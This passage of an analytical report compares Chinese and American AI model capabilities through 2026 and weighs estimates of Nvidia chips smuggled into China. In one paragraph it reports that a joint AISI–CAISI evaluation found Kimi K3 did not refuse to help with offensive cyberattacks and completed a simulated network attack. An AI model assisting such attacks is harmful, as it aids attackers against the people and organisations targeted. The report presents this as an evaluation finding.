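| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 4.9 |

The lag has gone up and down rather than steadily shrinking. The first row also makes China look further behind than it was. American scores barely moved in the year after GPT-4, so DeepSeek-V2 was nearly 14 months behind but only 3 points below the best American model at the time. K3 was 5 points below the leader, a larger gap than DeepSeek-V2's.

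### The claims of 2022 and 2023

The estimate that China was three years behind proved wrong, at least for models. DeepSeek-V2 came within 2 points of GPT-4's score 14 months after GPT-4 came out, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed it four months later. By January 2025, little more than two years after experts made the estimate, DeepSeek's R1 was about a month behind. The estimate may have been more accurate for chipmaking, where the Commission was still citing a five-year lag in 2024.

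Schmidt's claim is harder to assess because no pause took place. Taken literally, it is almost certainly true, since any delay to the leader helps whoever is second. But the scores for 2023 don't support what many people took the argument to mean, that a pause would give China the lead. If American laboratories had stopped for six months in April 2023, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data at the end of the pause would have been Alibaba's Qwen-14B, with 112.6 points against GPT-4's 126.2. The data leave out some closed Chinese models, including Baidu's, but it's unlikely that any of them scored 14 points higher than Qwen-14B.

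The best American score also rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, even though American laboratories did not pause. A pause could still have delayed their progress, because they spent those months on research that led to later models. But if Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that Chinese developers relied on American work, a pause would have slowed those developers too.

Toner, Xiao and Ding's description of the gap was accurate at the time. A review of the same debate, *Regulate or Compete?*, likewise concluded that the American lead was large enough to leave room for safety rules, even if they somewhat reduced innovation. But arguments that depend on the size of the lead must be rechecked as it changes. A six-month pause starting in July 2026 would have lasted longer than K3's measured lag, so Schmidt's worry was considerably more reasonable by then than when he voiced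 it.

### The other main measurements

An earlier Epoch AI comparison, with scores up to December 2025, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The four-month minimum conflicts with the 1.1 months for R1 in the table above, which uses newer scores. Epoch AI's scores change as it updates the index. DeepSeek-V3.2's score, for example, rose from 144.6 to 146.5, a difference equal to more than a month and a half of progress at the current pace.

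The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

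CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber security, the model most closely matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of a little over four months.

Epoch AI's scores put DeepSeek V4 Pro 8.5 months behind American models and GLM-5.2 6.9 months behind, in both cases slightly further than CAISI did. The scores therefore don't support any suspicion that CAISI, as part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, makes Chinese models look weak.

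However, the eight-month lag for V4 Pro applies only to DeepSeek. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and it was only five months behind in Epoch AI's data. Using the eight-month figure for China as a whole therefore overstates the country's lag by about three months.

The 2026 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of performance rankings several times, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News*. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has always been American, because a model can top one ranking without leading on a scale that combines dozens of tests.

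Tech Jacks Solutions went further and said the gap had effectively closed, because Epoch AI's index put China's Qwen3.5-Omni and three leading American models within three points of each other. Epoch AI's September data contradict this claim. In those data, no Chinese model released by the end of April 2026 scored above 151.0, 7.5 points below GPT-5.4 Pro.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight models with proprietary ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. He used the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from the public release of the first proprietary model with the same score to the release of the open model's weights. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3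 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind.

On 3 December, though, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind rather than 64, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. A writer could correctly cite either figure. Moonshot had also offered K3.1 Pro to paying customers 12 days before it published the weights, and counting from that earlier date would reduce the 64 days to 52.

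Raschka compared open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons often coincide because the leading open models are mostly Chinese, but Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro, so China was ahead in open-weight models.

### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

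CAISI and Epoch AI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts it only 2.2 months behind. It applies the same backward-looking rule to another Artificial Analysis index, the Intelligence Index, on which V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. For DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, the Intelligence Index gives the larger gap, 9.8 months compared with about 3.5 on Epoch AI's scale.

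Much of this comes from the choice of tests. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight in July 2026 was on agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and on short coding problems. He thinks the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. Epoch AI's method gives more credit for success on hard tests, on which Chinese models have done worse. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Which index is more useful depends on the purpose. A company choosing office software would probably want the Intelligence Index, while a government worried about new scientific or military abilities has more reason to look at the hard tests.

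Developers can also tune their models to particular tests, either deliberately or inadvertently, when the questions leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose data are private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. The larger gap on private tests is consistent with open-model developers having tuned more heavily to public tests than American companies had. But private tests may also be harder or cover different skills, so tuning need not explain the whole difference.

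Percentages are a worse measure of the gap than months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record-low 6% in July 2026, down from 9% a month earlier, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. How much a percentage means depends on where the scale begins. On Epoch AI's scale, K3 scored 3% less than Claude Fable 5, which sounds like a tie, but GPT-4, which was more than three years older, scored only 22% less.

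Price complicates the comparison further. CAISI found DeepSeek's models inferior on cost, but about six months later it found V4 Pro cheaper to run on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model it compared. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, Digital Watch reported. Prices per token can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but it generated 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

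A single score is also weak evidence of reliability. In a joint assessment with CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated corporate network and had it attempt a 32-step attack. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported. One success proves the model can do it and may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry, but a business wouldn't give important work to a system that finishes it one time in ten.

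Finally, all these comparisons use released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it did not release generally, on 7 April 2026, but its employees had been using it since 24 February. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, well above K3's. Counting from the day employees got access adds only nine days to K3's lag, since GPT-5.4 Pro came out soon afterwards. The forward-looking gap changes much more, because on scaling01's trend lines Chinese models would not reach Mythos Preview's level until March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but they have had less reason to hold them back. scaling01 also thinks American companies test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could add another month to the real gap.

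### Kimi K3, the second shock

Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew more attention than any Chinese model since DeepSeek's R1 eighteen months earlier. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Moonshot promised to publish them. In the company's own results, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, called it "a true frontier model" and predicted that it would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1.

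On 22 July Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time", after the release of K3 and a new Alibaba model. He quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank: "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

The claim about weeks partly held up. scaling01 calculated a lag of about 1.5 months, or roughly six weeks, on the Intelligence Index. From early results, he estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, and Epoch AI's later score puts the lag at the bottom of that range. K3 was also at or near the top in some kinds of work. It led a ranking of models on building web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that helps laboratories do AI research.

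Moonshot's selection of 35 tests favoured K3. scaling01 found that 24 of them covered vision or agentic tasks and none covered cyber security, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long texts. The selection also included no serious test of advanced mathematics. K3 still lost to Fable 5 on most of the tests, so Moonshot's own results didn't support the idea that China had caught up overall.

Cyber security was one of the missing subjects, and the evidence on it was mixed. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the newsletter of an Anthropic co-founder, reported that AISI had found the gap between open and closed models in cyber security shrank during 2026. But when AISI and CAISI tested K3 together, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, though it beat GLM-5.2 and every other open model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide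 margin*. K3 also did not refuse to help with attacks. That may matter more to defenders than the lag, since anyone with the weights can run the model without Moonshot's supervision.

### From September to December 2026

By mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Intelligence Index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. The Associated Press story *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) mentioned that drop, though its headline described China as closing the technology gap. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the agency that the gap was "narrow and fragile", which describes the record better than the headline does. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Mozilla report found China's open models four months behind and far cheaper to use. K3's lag on Epoch AI's scale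 was also close to four months, so "closing" was a fair description of the summer, though not of the few weeks before the story appeared.

Moonshot narrowed the gap again on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open or soon-to-be-open model had ever scored so well against the frontier. On this result alone, an analyst could have defended the view that China was almost level with the United States.

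Six weeks later, however, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on the same index, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* ("Chinese models all fall out of the top 10, has the China-US AI gap widened again?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. On 8 December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been 4 points. Chinese models had also mostly lost their price advantage. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at an average of $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

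Better American models explain part of the change. Huxiu reports that in a little over a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. But Artificial Analysis had also changed the index, raising the weight of non-public questions to 60% and of complex agent tasks to 55%. On the older version, K3.1 Pro was only 3 points behind in late October. If Huxiu's 12-point gap dates from about the same time, the index change accounts for roughly nine points of the apparent 15-point increase, and new models for six. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on 4 December, still put K3.1 Pro 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models.

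The new version may well be the better measure, because open models have done much worse on private tests. If so, the narrow gaps of July and October partly reflect the old tests. Either way, the difference between the December and January figures does not measure a decline in Chinese AI. Huxiu itself warned against judging Chinese AI by this one ranking, citing Chinese strengths in video generation, small models that run on phones and other devices, and industrial use.

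Forecasts based on these gaps have a poor record so far. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend lines for open and closed models on the Intelligence Index and predicted that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, in *Prediction*). On that day, Raschka found the best open model to be 93 days behind. scaling01's trend lines from July showed Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

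By late November some forecasters had turned pessimistic about China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation (training models on a stronger model's outputs). This is consistent with the September reports, because they described models already released, while nine months is the upper end of a forecast.

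The forecast is untested but plausible, because DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly that far behind in April. But the best Chinese models would have to fall much further behind for it to come true. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's level on Raschka's scale at the start of September 2026, so the best Chinese model will be nine months behind at the start of June 2027 if no Chinese laboratory has released anything better than K3.1 Pro by then. Moonshot took about three months to get from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

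## How many banned chips have reached China

How fast Chinese laboratories can catch up depends partly on their chips, some of which reached China in breach of American export controls. Nobody has counted these chips, and because selling them is legal inside China, there are no Chinese court cases to learn from. Analysts have to extrapolate from other evidence.

### From tens of chips to hundreds of thousands

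In 2023 reporters found smugglers moving tens of chips at a time. Most of the chips were A100s, which Chinese companies could also have stockpiled before the October 2022 ban. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, wrote in *AI Chip Smuggling into China* that smuggling was happening "to a limited extent" and warned that the quantities might grow. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites an October 2023 forecast that gave a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips reaching China illegally in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort.

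That forecast now looks low, since every later central estimate for 2024 is more than ten times higher. Those estimates don't refute it, because it only gave even odds of passing 12,500 and had no upper limit. But anyone who used it in 2024 to argue that smuggling was a minor problem was probably wrong.

Grunewald and Fist's own median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it in June 2025. According to a note in CNAS's online edition of the paper (2025), they simulated two routes: many small purchases through shell companies, and a few large purchases by cloud companies that pass on part of what they buy.

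Grunewald and Fist had several kinds of evidence that smuggling had grown. Six news outlets had reported large deals, including one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million and another worth $103 million. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have or chips that another dealer is also advertising.

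Elsewhere in the paper they were less careful. They wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, although by their own model the number could be as low as 10,000. They also wrote that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls. But in their median estimates, smuggled chips made up only 6% of the computing capacity China acquired that year for running models, and 10% of what it acquired for training them. The upper ends of their ranges, 30% and 40%, support the statement much better.

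Few cases of chip smuggling have been proven, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, would miss a lot of smuggling even if it worked very hard. It had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

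Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, projected Grunewald and Fist's estimate into 2025. Epoch AI credits him with a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e, but notes that it tried to derive this total itself by adding his 2025 numbers to Grunewald and Fist's 2024 numbers. Epoch AI dates his work to April 2025, and if that date is right, his figure for 2025 was mostly a forecast.

Epoch AI then published its own estimate in April 2026. The table gives the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

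| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| These two added together | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
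| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the combined earlier estimates in chips and 47% higher in processing power. Roughly half of the gap in processing power therefore comes from the number of chips smuggled, and the rest from their types. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the powerful Blackwell generation, while Zakaria assumed more H100s.

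The three estimates agree, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's number, and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from their work. A mistake in Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about dealers would affect all three estimates.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. That was roughly 3% of the world's AI compute, about as much as the American company xAI had at the time. At the low end of Epoch AI's estimated range, smuggled chips would still make up around a fifth of China's compute. These figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

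### Counting chips as they leave

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other on chips for sale in China. The two estimates should be similar because a smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain before it is sold in China.

For the first count, which it calls diversion, Epoch AI listed 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or were missing. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student with six chips, while the two largest, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the processing power. Neither of the two largest cases had gone to trial when Epoch AI did its calculation.

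Epoch AI then made three adjustments. It discounted cases where it was unclear how many chips had arrived, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It allowed for false or exaggerated reports by assuming that about 80% of what people alleged was accurate. Finally, it divided the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that becomes public.

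A rough calculation using the midpoint of each range gives about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, and the other ten cases add about 28,000. Eighty per cent of the sum is roughly 152,000. The total then depends heavily on the detection rate, which is applied in the last step.

| Detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 24.5% | 620,000 |
| 28% | 540,000 |
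| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The same evidence therefore supports a total of 190,000 or 1.5 million, depending on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its guess at that share partly on research into other hidden offences, which suggests that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expected chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some illicit trades because catching a repeat offender once can expose earlier shipments.

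Epoch AI gives two ranges for this rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The note probably better reflects what went into the model. Its median of 24.5% is the geometric midpoint of 10% and 60% (the square root of 10 × 60), as you would expect if the model used a lognormal, a standard lopsided distribution. The geometric midpoint of 10% and 80% is 28%, but the main text gives a median of 25%.

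However, the published results don't confirm this. Epoch AI's diversion count has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, which is slightly closer to the rough calculation's result for the wider range. That calculation is too crude to show which range was used, and only the simulation code could. The choice of range has little effect on the median or the top of the estimate. It mainly affects the bottom, because a detection rate of 80% allows for much less smuggling than one of 60%.

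A bigger problem is that the detection rate probably depends on the size of the scheme. A rate of 25% means that three times as much smuggled compute went undetected as was detected. If a $2.5 billion operation is more likely to attract investigators than a person carrying chips in a suitcase, the known cases contain more of the total volume than a single rate suggests, and the estimate is too high. But investigations can also stay secret for a long time. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer in the Supermicro case long before the public heard of it, and there may be other such cases now.

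### Counting chips on sale

The second count, which Epoch AI calls resale, starts with dealers inside China. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell controlled chips and spoke to 11. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

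Following Grunewald and Fist, Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 dealers were active in 2024 (a 90% interval) and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year (a 95% interval). Because these ranges are so lopsided, the geometric mean is again the sensible midpoint. It gives about 75 dealers selling 1,565 chips each, or about 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also thought that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, because some buyers arrange their own imports, which raises the total for the year to about 144,000.

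That is very close to Grunewald and Fist's 140,000, as expected, because both estimates use the same assumptions about dealers. At the extremes, the market would have handled fewer than 8,000 chips if 38 dealers had sold 204 each, and 1.8 million if 150 dealers had sold 12,000 each.

The midpoint calculation also understates the total that the assumptions imply, because a few big dealers can outsell dozens of small ones. If each of the 75 dealers' sales varied independently across the range, their total would probably be around 200,000 rather than 118,000. Epoch AI chose something in between, combining conditions that affect every dealer in a given year with differences between individual dealers.

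There were fewer reports on the number of dealers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened that range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much bigger sellers between April and July, when the H20 needed a licence and Chinese buyers looked for alternatives. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold in those months, about $400 million worth through one dealer, Gate of the Era. For both years together, the resale count has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

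The main objection to this method is that it may count some chips twice. Grunewald and Fist report that most of the dealers whom journalists interviewed worked with several distributors. If one dealer buys 500 chips from another and resells them, both will truthfully report selling 500. Dealers also have a reason to exaggerate to a reporter who might be a customer. The method could also miss some chips, because journalists can only find dealers who advertise, and the largest buyers may never need a dealer.

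### How the two counts become one

Epoch AI gives the diversion count more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale count's 700,000 than to the diversion count's 530,000. This is because Epoch AI repeatedly draws a random value from each distribution and averages the two. Both distributions have long upper tails, so occasional very high values pull the averages up.

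Averaging also makes the final interval narrower than that of either count. This is reasonable if the two methods' errors are independent, since an underestimate in one will often offset an overestimate in the other. But the errors are only partly independent, because five of the 12 cases appear in both counts, and the dealers in the Financial Times report may have been selling some of the same servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. If we treat the two counts as competing estimates and pool them, the 90% interval widens to roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

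Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. This is slightly too strong, since its own interval starts at 290,000 and leaves about a 5% chance that the total is lower than that. Its quarterly figures are not separate evidence that smuggling was rising in 2024, because Epoch AI calculated them by dividing the annual estimate according to Nvidia's H100 output.

### Supermicro

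The largest case involves servers made by the Californian company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China.

The $2.5 billion figure usually used to describe this smuggling case is what a company in Southeast Asia paid for servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that "most" of those servers went on to China. The only amount that prosecutors expressly say reached China is at least $510 million worth of servers, between late April and mid-May 2025.

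If those servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, $510 million bought about 29,000 H100e in a few weeks. That is a fifth of the 141,000 in Epoch AI's list, and more than the other ten smaller cases combined. Those weeks may not have been typical, since they came just after the United States restricted the H20.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, Startup Fortune, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three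 men.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed but much weaker evidence of its size, since a person can admit to a conspiracy without establishing how many servers arrived. Liaw's trial may produce a firmer number. If it shows that only the $510 million worth of servers reached China, Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips would fall considerably, because Epoch AI counts about four H100e in the total for every one in a known case.

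### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 50,000 chips, mostly Blackwells, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

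Missing chips are not necessarily in China. They could be in storage, at sites Nvidia never inspected, or with buyers in other countries. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed hadn't wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Megaspeed's reluctance is suspicious, but it also means that Nvidia's count was incomplete.

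Epoch AI was right to allow for anything between none and all of the Megaspeed chips having reached China, but this one unresolved case greatly affects the estimate. In the rough calculation above, with a detection rate of 24.5%, the total is about 440,000 H100e if none of them reached China and 800,000 if they all did.

The US government has been investigating for more than two years but has not published an answer. In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

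Accounts of what happened next differ. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes a pause in Commerce's inquiry to that request, and adds that nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that Commerce paused after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The joint statement mentions no pause, and neither explanation establishes where the chips are.

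On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption that it will refuse any licence to supply them. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in" diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that Commerce doesn't state in the rule that any diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, according to ChinaTechNews's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

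The listing shows that officials from several departments thought the risk was serious, but it does not prove that the 50,000 chips went to China. The officials needed to find only a risk, and they acted after a week and a half of intense public attention to the company. The allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips to China is untested.

### Reuters' tally of Chinese projects

Chinese plans to use restricted chips are another source of evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, and found more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) worth of computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips. The results appear in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

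This evidence is valuable because it comes from the Chinese buyers' own paperwork, not from dealers or American prosecutors. It shows that demand extends well beyond the big technology companies, to universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. Some of the projects were already using restricted chips.

The total can't be converted into a number of smuggled chips because it includes plans and signed contracts as well as finished projects, and covers buildings and power systems as well as chips. One site in Gansu province was due to install thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of the year, but Reuters couldn't tell whether they had arrived. Some of the chips may also have been bought legally. Besides H100s, the projects use H800s and H200s, which Chinese companies could lawfully buy at certain times.

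Even if the whole $3 billion had been spent on smuggled H100s at $50,000 each, the price in the $120 million order, it would have bought only about 60,000. Epoch AI's estimate is more than ten times as high. The tally is consistent with that estimate, because buyers of smuggled chips have good reason not to publish a tender, but does not confirm it.

Reuters also reported an estimate by the market research firm IDC that Nvidia supplied 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia said in August that it was effectively shut out of that market, and the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler described H200 exports as "minimal" in July. The gap might reflect a lot of smuggling and is a good reason to investigate, but it can't be used to estimate how much smuggling took place. Reuters warns that the figures measure different things. Nvidia was describing its own sales, and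 IDC may have counted chips that Nvidia sold to somebody else much earlier.

### What Nvidia said

NPR reports that Nvidia and Huang said for years that nobody was diverting the company's most advanced chips to China. Nvidia gave much the same answer when a House committee asked about its Singapore sales in 2025.

Huang reversed this position in December 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after more than 11 hours of questions from House investigators, he conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. On 3 December he said so in public to the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the problem arises after computer makers have bought Nvidia's chips and built them into servers.

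An admission that hurts the person making it usually deserves some weight, and Huang's refutes the claim that chips weren't reaching China, but he gave no figure. He also said that Nvidia was learning about companies linked to Megaspeed "through media reports, just as you are". To that extent his testimony isn't an independent source, because he had been reading the same articles as Epoch AI.

The senators were more interested in what Huang had known earlier. Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors. Huang defended his record, saying "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. But he also said he had learnt of the government's investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. He could still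 have believed there was no diversion, since an investigation isn't proof, but from then on a flat denial was riskier than saying "we don't know". A Republican senator has asked for the letters in which the Commerce Department told Nvidia of its concerns. Those letters would help to settle what the company knew.

On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche repeated this on 6 December, according to *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia says it complies with the export rules.

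However, the department does not seem to have investigated very thoroughly. It had not opened a formal investigation into Huang by the time President Trump pushed for his return as chief executive after a brief resignation in November, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Blanche relied on the investigations of Supermicro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was a cooperating witness and not a target. Reuters' sources said the conclusion could change as those investigations continued.

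Even a thorough investigation that cleared Nvidia would reveal little about how many chips were smuggled, though people cite the Justice Department to show that the number was small. Exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, and Grunewald and Fist argue that this encourages chip companies to check no more than they must. BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. A manufacturer could therefore lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips without committing a crime.

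### Large, but how damaging?

The evidence supports the claim that smuggling was large, if "large" means tens of thousands of advanced chips a year. Sun has pleaded guilty in a case where prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China within weeks, and Huang no longer denies that smuggling happens. Nvidia's long-standing claim that nobody was diverting its best chips was wrong. The specific totals, including Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e, are untested because there is no count to check them against. The totals also stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thought smuggling might decline after the authorities broke up several big operations, but gave no estimate for 2026.

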